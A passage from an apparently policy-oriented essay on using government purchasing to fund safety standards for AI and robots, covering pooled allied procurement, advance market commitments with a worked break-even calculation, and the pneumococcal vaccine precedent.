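Allied governments could do the same, and the Common Criteria show that countries can agree to accept each other's certificates. But even a large alliance might not be enough for general-purpose models. If it spent ten times the Pentagon's maximum for one developer, that would be $1 billion a year, or about 7% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February, which is still below the military's share of the chip market in 1979. Pooling looks more useful for products such as hospital robots, where the members together would make up most of the market.

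A large pool can push prices so low that suppliers lose interest. It can also commit everyone to a poor standard, a danger that Simcoe and Toffel point out for green buildings. The danger is greater if the firms that wrote the standard wanted to avoid stricter rules.

### Promising to buy in advance

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, or exists only in small quantities. The buyers publish what the product must do, how many they will buy and what they will pay. Suppliers pay for development themselves, and if nobody succeeds, the buyers pay nothing. Mowery writes that early military demand for circuits worked much like a prize, because the prospect of large orders led Texas Instruments to invest its own money.

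For the depots, buyers might promise a fixed payment for the guarantee in each of the first 100 installations. The supplier has to spend $F$ on development, has a probability $p$ of success, and then spends $c$ on each of $N$ installations. Ignoring interest and later sales, it expects to break even if the payment per depot is at least

$$P = c + \frac{F}{pN}.$$

If development costs £20 million, the chance of success is 60% and each installation costs £50,000, the payment per depot has to be about £383,000. At £300,000, no sensible firm would start. If two firms expect to succeed and share the orders equally, each can count on only 50 of the 100 depots, and the payment has to rise to about £717,000. The buyers therefore have to choose between promising a lower payment that may attract one supplier and a higher one that may attract several.

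The commitment can also cap the price afterwards, which is how private buyers could benefit. In return for the high early payments, the supplier might agree to provide the guarantee to anyone, including private warehouses, for no more than £70,000. Without such a term, a successful supplier would have a publicly funded monopoly.

The best-known example is a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of death among young children. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a scheme to supply it to poorer countries. Manufacturers could receive $7 a dose at first, but then had to keep supplying the vaccine for no more than $3.50. They supplied it on a large scale. But suitable vaccines were already on sale or in late development, so the scheme is better evidence that a commitment can expand production than that it can lead to an invention.

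Suppliers also have to believe the promise. A US agency generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't appropriated, so a multi-year commitment would need its own legislation or money set aside at the start. Otherwise a new administration could cancel the scheme after a supplier had spent its £20 million.

The buyers must also write the specification before they have seen a product, and then pay whoever meets it. If a robot met the specification's wording but was plainly dangerous, they could reject it in an ordinary purchase, but after an advance commitment that would look like breaking the promise. They could reduce this problem by announcing at the start that a red team must also approve every product.
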